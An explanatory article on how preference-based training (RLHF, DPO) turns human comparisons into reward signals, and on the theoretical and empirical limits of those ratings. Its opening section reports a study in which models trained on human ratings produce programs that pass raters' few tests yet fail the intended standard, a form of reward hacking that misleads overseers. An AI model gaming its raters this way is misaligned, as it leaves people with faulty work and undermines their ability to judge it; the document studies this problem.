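# What AI systems can learn about an intended standard from human ratings

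## How human ratings become a training signal

Preference-based training is a family of methods that train an AI system using human judgements of its outputs. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and training on many thousands of these choices makes the system more likely to give the kind of answer people choose. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models that only continued text into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Developers who use it usually want correct answers or working code, and they hope that the answers people prefer will have those qualities.

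Programming provides a clear example of human ratings favoring something other than the intended standard. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave university students with Python experience ten minutes to decide whether a program solved an algorithmic problem. The students could write test inputs and run the program on them. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple, with no awkward inputs such as very large integers. APPS, the benchmark that supplied the problems, has about 34 tests per problem, which people wrote without a time limit. Some wrong programs passed every test a student tried, usually three to five tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

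Training on human ratings involves an intended standard, a rating and a predicted rating. The intended standard is what the developers want an output to meet, whether or not anyone can check it. For a program, that means giving the right result on every valid input. The rating is the human judgement that training draws on, such as a score, a thumbs-up or a choice between two outputs. The predicted rating is a number that a machine computes, because having people rate every output in a training run would cost too much. It usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that has learned to predict ratings. Wen and colleagues had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule that gave a program 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 if it did not. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the APPS tests, which is a much stricter criterion but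 still a stand-in for the intended standard.

The training process uses only the predicted rating. That prediction is learned from the ratings of people who apply the standard as best they can in the time they have. A program that handles ordinary inputs but breaks on rare ones can get a high predicted rating and a high human rating while failing the standard.

### From comparisons to scores

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already learned to answer questions by imitating human-written examples. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. The starting policy writes two outputs for one prompt, and a rater says which is better, which gives one comparison. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters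 rank four to nine outputs at once; a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the better output. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an early eight-point scale of this kind, though the developers still reduced each rating to a win or loss before training on it.

The reward model reads a prompt and an output and returns one number, r. Nobody has told it what the number should be, since the raters only ever said "this one". To get from choices to scores, the developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

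P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If two outputs have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If A scores one point higher, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731, so raters should prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of three points gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a difference in Elo points estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

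The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that human-written answers averaged zero.

Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable, the method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. In practice the developers minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

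loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model already scores the chosen output one point above the other, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the chosen output one point below, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes harder to reverse the order. When raters disagree about a pair, the best-fitting gap between the scores depends on how their choices split. If 73 out of 100 pick A, the loss is lowest when A scores log(73/27), or almost exactly one point, above the other output. The gap therefore reflects the share of raters who chose A, which need not match how much better A is.

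The raters whom Ouyang and colleagues used for training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of these raters predicted those raters' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as a second rater's choice would have. Both accuracy figures measure agreement with raters, not how often the raters were right.

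The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes, but it assumes their probability falls toward zero as the gap between the two options' scores widens. Christiano and colleagues thought raters would still make some mistakes on obvious comparisons, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%. Neither version has a term for systematic error, which leans in one direction and so remains however many ratings are averaged.

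### From scores to a trained policy

With a reward model in hand, the developers let the policy write outputs, score them, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output that the policy π writes for it, and π₀ is the starting model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the outputs the policy now writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. An output that has become ten times as likely as it was under π₀ contributes log 10, about 2.3, which lowers the reward by about 2.3β points. The developers choose β, and a large value keeps the policy close to π₀.

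The penalty is there because the reward model learned from a narrow sample, mostly comparisons between outputs typical of the starting model, so its scores for very different outputs are extrapolations. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as the main reason for the penalty, and add that the penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a guard against over-optimisation, which is training against a reward model past the point where outputs stop improving by the intended standard.

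As a different safeguard, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the system's behaviour changed, so that the reward model could learn from the new behaviour. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, a system learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Rater error cannot explain this failure, because the comparisons in that test came from the game's real score, not from human raters. The early comparisons covered too little of the game for the reward model to learn to recognise winning play.

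The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible policy gives each output the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The starting model proposes, in effect, and the reward re-weights. With β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies an output's odds against its rival by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by about 22,000, so a modest preference in the data can become a near-certainty in the trained system.

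Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read this solution backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then the reward must equal β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels from the score gap. Substituting what remains into the reward-model loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO):

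loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the policy, without training a separate reward model or sampling new outputs during training. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, and in the original paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it performed as well or better. But it uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry model of how people choose, and the policy's own probabilities act as an implicit reward model. If the comparisons leave out something about the intended standard, DPO will not recover it.

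### Why developers ask for ratings

These methods exist because many standards are easier to recognise than to write down. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People can easily recognise a scrambled egg, but someone would have to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition would reward behaviour that satisfies it but ruins the egg. In their own demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in sequence, landing upright each time, without anyone having to define a backflip. It learned from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

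Demonstrations are the obvious alternative, and most training recipes include some. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists their drawbacks: someone has to be able to perform the task well, the system struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act. Scores out of ten would also avoid these problems, but Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their scores.

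The argument assumes that people can recognize a good output when they see one. This is a safe assumption for a backflip, but ten minutes and a handful of tests were not enough to reveal a program's fault on rare inputs.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the idea of quantifying preferences from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures to modern control theory. It treats a reward model as a target for optimisation and warns against taking it for an accurate picture of human values. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two machine learning groups independently proposed learning from pairwise preferences in 2011, in settings far simpler than today's.

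Christiano and colleagues extended learning from human comparisons to deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, results ranged from beating ordinary reinforcement learning to never clearing the first level. For one game, the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing cost $25, which made the method look practical.

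Researchers then moved from games to text, starting with tasks such as summarising. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the full sequence to GPT-3, with about 40 contractors and comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, trained with nearly the same method.

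InstructGPT's main result is itself a human rating, and the raters' instructions changed during the project. The team told them to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the team "really" cared about. The gap between the training ratings and the intended standard was partly deliberate, since the researchers had not yet settled when a model should refuse a request.

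By 2026, human ratings are one of several training signals. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses them alongside rewards that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI grader applies. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human comparisons also have an indirect use. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model that writes rubrics earns reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

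When people's choices are the reference, developers can measure how well a stand-in predicts those choices, but it is harder to know whether the stand-in tracks the intended standard. In the programming study, which had an independent check of correctness, the two-test rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one student's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts. A system trained to predict those verdicts would therefore have done better by learning the rule than by learning what makes a program correct.

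## What error-free comparisons reveal

Suppose a rater sees and understands everything a system did and has no systematic error. The rater still makes mistakes, but only in the pattern the Bradley–Terry model assumes, often when two outputs are almost equally good and hardly ever when one is far better. Real raters fall well short of this, but the ideal rater is a useful starting point because anything this rater's comparisons leave open is a limit of comparisons as evidence, which more careful rating will not remove.

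### From choice frequencies to values

Call everything a system does on a task, from start to finish, a trajectory, and write G for its total value by the intended standard. For a chatbot, a trajectory may be a single answer. The ideal rater picks trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 with probability

p = σ(k · (G₁ − G₂))

The number k describes how closely the rater's choices follow value. If k is zero, every choice is a coin toss. If k is very large, the rater almost always picks the better trajectory. Each value of p corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so developers who know k can run the formula backwards:

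G₁ − G₂ = (1/k) · log(p / (1 − p))

With unlimited comparisons, the choice probabilities determine the value of every possible trajectory up to a single additive constant. With k = 1, for example, a rater who picks the first trajectory 88% of the time values it two points more than the other. Developers who ask about every pair often enough can set one trajectory's value to zero and calculate the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this short argument for a result from *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

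The constant does no harm, because it raises every policy's average value by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

Comparisons of whole trajectories don't determine how the value divides among the steps. A reward function that adds a bonus early and subtracts it later gives the same totals as one that never adds it. This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice of policy in the environment where the raters made their comparisons. Skalse and colleagues also show that if raters compare fragments as well, down to single steps, the reward for every possible step becomes identifiable. Even then, the comparisons don't constrain the reward for steps that were impossible in training, so a reward function carried over to a new environment may be arbitrary there.

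How often a rater prefers one trajectory to another can show how much better it is only if the rater sometimes makes mistakes. A rater who never makes mistakes picks the better trajectory 100% of the time, however large or small the difference, so the frequencies reveal only the order. Accordingly, Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless comparisons carry less information than noisy ones that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

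Knowing the order of the outcomes is enough for a system that can simply pick one, but not when chance plays a part. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a third lies somewhere between. If the system must choose between the third outcome for certain and a fifty-fifty gamble between the best and the worst, it should take the certain outcome if that is worth 0.9 and gamble if it is worth 0.1, even though the order is the same in both cases. An error-free rater could reveal the difference by comparing gambles, which would fix all the values up to a constant and a choice of scale, but raters in preference-based training normally compare individual outputs.

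### When comparisons give only order

A language model faces a similar gamble whenever it applies one strategy to many queries and cannot distinguish those the strategy suits. The table follows an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025), in which a model has three answering strategies and must use the same one for three queries it cannot distinguish.

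| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Here each query is a ballot. A beats both rivals on the first two queries and loses to both on the third, so it gets four points. C comes second every time and gets three. A wins even though C is worth more and the rater made no mistakes.

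No rule that uses only the rankings can solve the problem. If C were worth 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, the rater would rank the strategies exactly as before, but C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. The rule would have to give the same answer in both cases. Choosing A is a reasonable hedge because it achieves 74% of the best possible value if C is worth 0.9 per query, while choosing C achieves only 15% if C is worth 0.1.

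Bradley–Terry noise would remove the difficulty. With k = 1, the rater would pick A over C about 52.5% of the time on each of the first two queries, and C over A about 71% of the time on the third. Those frequencies imply that A leads C by 0.1 on each of the first two queries and trails by 0.9 on the third, so C is ahead by 0.7 overall.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the loss from having only the order can be much larger than in this small example. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed stock of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use on which query. The model sorts queries into internal categories, and there are far more queries than categories or strategies. The training method gets unlimited noiseless comparisons and can request new ones as it goes. Even so, for any such model and any training method, there is some standard by which the best obtainable model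 beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. It has 100 strategies and a model that cannot tell any queries apart. The queries fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite strategy. Whatever the training method, a model trained on these rankings must use at least one of the ten favourites 10% of the time or less. Under values compatible with the rankings, this neglected strategy could be worth 1 on its own group's queries, where all others are worth almost nothing, and every strategy could be worth about 0.01 on the remaining queries. The trained model would then average about 0.019 per query, while always using the neglected strategy would average 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about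 51.

This is a worst-case result. It guarantees that a bad standard exists for each training method, but the standards developers care about may not resemble it. Describing training as choosing among existing strategies is also a simplification, though Zhao and colleagues cite evidence for it, such as the finding that base models already contain the reasoning behaviours that later training brings out.

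Their theorem has a variant with noisy choices, which at first seems to contradict the positive result. In the variant, the rater picks A over C with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(C))

where u is value. Only the ratio of the two values matters. A rater picks an answer worth 0.9 over one worth 0.1 in 90% of cases, and does the same with answers worth 0.009 and 0.001. Developers therefore cannot distinguish a query on which a great deal is at stake from one on which every answer is nearly worthless. The loss can now grow in proportion to the number of strategies, leaving aside logarithmic factors.

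Both results hold because they assume different links between value and choice. In the version that Skalse and colleagues use, an answer chosen 90% of the time at k = 1 is worth 2.2 points more than the other. In the variant, it is worth nine times as much. Replacing each value with its logarithm turns the second formula into the first, so both fit the same comparisons equally well, and developers cannot tell which is right by collecting more. If they assume the first link when the second holds, they will maximise the average logarithm of value instead of average value, which can favour a different policy.

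There is also reason to doubt that frequencies track importance under any formula. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements: removing an obvious spelling mistake, and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly every rater would choose each improvement, so the frequencies are almost identical. They also point out that most real datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. The frequency for a pair is therefore never observed, and the reward model has to estimate it from similar pairs.

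Zhao and colleagues suggest that backtracking, in which a model stops to check or redo its own reasoning, is a real strategy of type C. It is usually unnecessary but sometimes saves the answer. They collected pairs of correct answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the rater. Given the shortest available answer of each kind and instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT, Gemini chose the direct answer on 72% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the reasoning questions. The pattern matches the example, but the rater was a language model, and the researchers did not test whether training a policy on these choices made its reasoning worse.

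### Raters who differ in unrecorded ways

Now suppose the three columns of the table represent three raters judging answers to one query. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with k = 20, so even a gap of 0.1 produces an 88% preference. Developers who kept each rater's choices separate could recover all the gaps and pick C. If they pool the choices instead, A beats C 59% of the time, and a standard reward model will rank A first.

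Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, which they define as anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the rater's passing mood, or the instructions that applied when the rater made the choice. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, a reward model trained in the usual way ranks outputs by Borda count, which here is an output's average chance of beating the others. This happens because the best-fitting scores must reproduce each output's total share of wins, so outputs with more wins get higher scores.

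Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information makes an answer worth 0.1 points less to 80% of users and a full point more to the other 20%. Including it raises the average by 0.12 points, but users prefer the answer without it in four out of five comparisons, so training will teach the chatbot to leave it out.

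Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model orders outputs by their average value if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every output. The Pell Grant case does not meet this condition, because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about other content. Even if the majority prefers the output with the higher average in every pair, the reward model may not order outputs by average value, because a Borda count also depends on which other outputs are in the pool. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context. They add that giving little weight to extreme preferences can be good, because a policy that catered to the most extreme raters might be dangerous.

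Borda counting also rewards insincere ratings. In the table, the third rater likes B best, finds C almost as good and dislikes A, which would otherwise win. By ranking C above B, this rater can raise C to four points, tying it with A.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of scores for each answer. They used an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and they did not tell the model which criterion applied. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of the jailbreak prompts tested, which are designed to get round a model's safety training. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method finds outputs on which the ratings conflict and scores them cautiously, but it does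 not recover the average value.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value pooling can cost. They borrow a measure from voting theory called distortion: the average value of the best available policy divided by that of the policy a method produces, in the worst case over all populations of raters. A distortion of 1 means no loss. Each rater in their model has private values between 0 and 1 and follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

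(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

when there are many options. They illustrate this with raters who would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. That makes k about 4.6 and the unavoidable distortion about 2.34.

This bound comes from a population in which about 10% of raters value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 90% value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.05. With k = 4.6, every pair of answers splits the raters evenly, so nothing in the comparisons distinguishes the special answer from the rest, even though its average value is about 0.104, against 0.045 for each of the others. The minority's preference is twenty times as strong, but a rater can at most choose the preferred answer every time, and the majority's mild preference is enough to cancel that out.

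Unlike the loss in Zhao and colleagues' theorem, the loss in this model does not grow with the number of options, because the raters' noise still carries some information about strength. As k rises and the choices approach a pure ordering, the bound rises without limit. Developers might be able to beat the bound by collecting several comparisons from each rater and recording who gave which, because the minority's choices would then show a pattern.

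RLHF does worse than the best possible method. When nothing holds the policy close to the starting model, RLHF always chooses the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 in their example. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) improved this bound for raters who rank all the options, proving that Borda count has at most twice the unavoidable distortion, or about 4.7.

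A limit on KL divergence can greatly increase distortion. Suppose raters mostly compare answers a and b with a popular third answer, c, which the starting model rarely writes. Nearly everyone finds a slightly useful and b worthless, but a tiny group loves b, and their votes make b beat c slightly more often than a does. The reward model therefore scores b above a. The policy cannot move far enough to write c, so it writes b. Gölz and colleagues show that the resulting distortion can grow exponentially with k. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other permitted policy, keeps distortion at the minimum of 2.34 even here.

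This exponential result depends on raters comparing a very different mix of outputs from the one the starting model writes. In practice, raters often compare outputs that the starting model wrote, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be in that case.

### Asking how much better

If the missing information is strength of preference, developers could ask for it, and even a small amount might help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result in which the loss stays below a constant factor while the number of numerical questions grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

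Whitfill and Slocum use their own impossibility proof to argue for collecting such data. In their proof, one model gives the better answer to one prompt, and a second model gives the better answer to another. Two developers may agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data will be identical, so any training method will select the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

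Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Money has a meaningful scale, unlike marks out of five, where a 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a 1. Five raters gave over 25,000 such judgements on chatbot answers, and reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that the policy's implicit score gap between two answers had to match the stated amount.

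In the first experiment, raters judged answers to three prompts and also said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. This is the most direct test of the idea, but the researchers had piloted several set-ups and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference. In a second experiment, an existing reward model, rather than people, supplied exact preference strengths, and the modified method earned 50% more average reward. This shows how valuable accurate strengths would be, but the experiment did not test whether people can provide them.

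Full training on the human data gave mixed results. On held-out comparisons, the modified method favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%. Weighting the comparisons by the stated amounts widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. On differences of style, DPO led by 66.7% to 55.6%, as one would expect if the modified method gave up small improvements for larger ones. The modified method's advantage depended heavily on β, the weight that keeps the policy close to its starting point. On the unweighted measure, it led by 65% to 50% when β was 0.01, but both methods scored only 34% when β was 0.25.

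Whether people report strength reliably is still uncertain. Christiano and colleagues had preferred comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores. Whitfill and Slocum found about 67% agreement between raters on a small shared set, and each training example came from a single rater. Raters never paid the amounts they named. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different, but a rater judging a stranger's medical question has little personal stake in the answer. To make raters comparable, they divided each person's amounts by that person's typical spread. This puts everyone on the same scale only if all raters care equally strongly on average, but in the Pell Grant example one group cares much more than the rest.

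Developers could also try to infer strength without asking raters for it. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses indirect signals, such as how long a rater takes to choose, assuming they indicate relative strength among similar comparisons. This method recovered strength better than training on choices alone, but the paper leaves open whether response times become useful for simpler rating tasks.

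## Errors in ratings and why more ratings do not expose them

The ideal rater in the last section saw everything and made only the mistakes that the Bradley–Terry model allows for. Real raters also judge things they cannot see, and they tend to prefer answers with features that the developers never meant to reward.

A basic check is to ask the same person the same question twice. In the data behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers and picked the same side in 68.0% of them. They picked the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. If each judgement is an independent draw, someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2²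 = 0.68.

### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing happens when people rate AI outputs, and sorts ratings into four kinds.

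Standard training treats four kinds of rating alike, but only one of them, a genuine preference, reflects a view that the rater held before the question and would still hold after it. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but must enter something. A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can reverse it, as when people react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A measurement artefact comes from misreading the task or not reading the output.

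A genuine preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded or the options are reordered, and it should fit the person's answers to related questions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this consistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts on a similar scale. The researchers counted a pair of near-identical items as inconsistent if one person's scores for them differed by at least 15 points. They found that 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In an appendix, they used a far larger pool of PRISM pairs and got 54.9%, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of pairs.

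PRISM contained 44 cases in which someone scored identical exchanges inconsistently. The researchers classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. These counts cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification also depended on the researchers' own view of which subjects a person could have a preference about.

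Data from PluriHarms can be used to test whether rewording a prompt changes its ratings. The researchers considered the prompts in three pairs equivalent, but people's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a rephrased version of it. In four other pairs, one prompt was worse by the researchers' criteria, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. People scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower than the other in 7.9% of cases.

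The paper's headline finding is that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. The 13.19 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. To compare labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all annotators, 17 prompts changed label when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes are about 11%, and the result comes close to the published 18.6% only if both counts are added together.

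This analysis also defines "inconsistency" differently, as how much a person's scores vary within a theme such as privacy or child harm, relative to random sets of that person's scores. Someone who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will therefore look less consistent than someone who rates everything in it near 100. This may explain part of the strong correlation (−0.65) between inconsistency and average harm rating. The correlation still shows that less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, so including them makes the pooled ratings more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering them out would give a better reward model. Developers could not easily screen for such annotators in advance, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Showing annotators 5% of items twice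 would add only about 5% to the cost.

### Length, tone and the limits of measurement

Other errors recur across ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people were less likely to notice factual errors when the tone was assertive. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported that training a model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement from RLHF.

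Newer measurements of the ratings themselves show milder biases. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that longer answers were slightly more likely to win and that chosen answers had a slightly more positive tone, but chosen and rejected answers overlapped a lot. Preferring longer answers can also be justified. *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that good legal work covers edge cases and may therefore need more words. In its tests, the researchers built an order of quality into the outputs. Human comparisons matched that order with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, while rubric scores for the same kind of outputs reached only 0.15. Comparisons can therefore carry much information about quality even if raters have biases.

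A reward model's biases are an unreliable guide to the raters' biases because some come from other sources. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open-source reward model before and after training on 160,800 comparisons released by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the dialogues for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature changed the model's score. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points before training and raised it by 2.09 afterwards. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points before training and by 0.81 afterwards, so the model already favored eloquence, and training on these ratings weakened that preference.

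The trained model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs. On pairs where the model had disagreed with the human both before and after training, GPT-4 agreed with the human only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where the model had agreed both times. Some of the disagreements may therefore be mistakes by the human raters that the reward model did not copy. Reward models also make mistakes that most people don't. In an example from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), most people chose an answer with specific technical details, while reward models scored a vague overview higher.

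### Errors that average out and errors that stay

Collecting more ratings reduces random error. If each rater independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, a majority of 11 raters will be right about 99% of the time. But when raters share a bias, more ratings make the wrong result look more certain. If a confident tone leads 60% of raters to pick the worse answer, a majority of 11 will be wrong about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

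Two of the PluriHarms pairs illustrate the difference. When the researchers reworded a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, and the averages for the two versions were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed their score by more than 30 points, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. If the two requests are equivalent, that drop is a systematic error, and recruiting more people would only measure it more precisely.

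A reward model learns systematic errors because they help it predict ratings. Suppose a rater gives every long answer a bonus b on top of its value G. The chance of picking a long answer A over a short answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) + b − G(B))

If A is worse by half a point on G and the bonus b is 1, the rater will pick A about 62% of the time, and the best-fitting reward model will score A half a point higher. A model that had learned G alone would have a higher training loss because it would predict these choices less well. Testing on new ratings won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same bonus.

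Consistency checks miss such errors too. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who interpret "helpful" differently, as informative, emotionally supportive, or actionable. A rater who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will pass every repeat test while rating a quality the developers did not ask about.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the distinction to raters' state of mind at work. If stress affects raters' choices in unrelated ways, the effects average out. If distressing work pushes most raters the same way for a long period, the shift remains in the pooled data, even when the raters never influence one another. The choices of raters who share working conditions may also shift together, so that a thousand ratings provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones. The paper offers a hypothesis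 and a plan for testing it, but no data. It notes that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and that much less exists for people who compare chatbot answers.

Limited attention causes a subtler problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that the log odds of picking one answer over another are

η + β · Δ

where Δ is how much better the first answer would look after full consideration, β is the attention the rater brings to that comparison, and η is a default lean, for example towards a familiar format. With no default lean, an answer that is 4 points better but gets an attention of 0.05 will win 55% of the time. So will an answer that is 0.2 points better and gets an attention of 1. Xing describes the second comparison as hard because the answers are close, and the first as hard because the difference is hidden. The Bradley–Terry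 model treats both as close. For a small difference, a tenth of the attention means that developers need about a hundred times as many ratings to establish which answer is better. If attention is zero, no number is enough.

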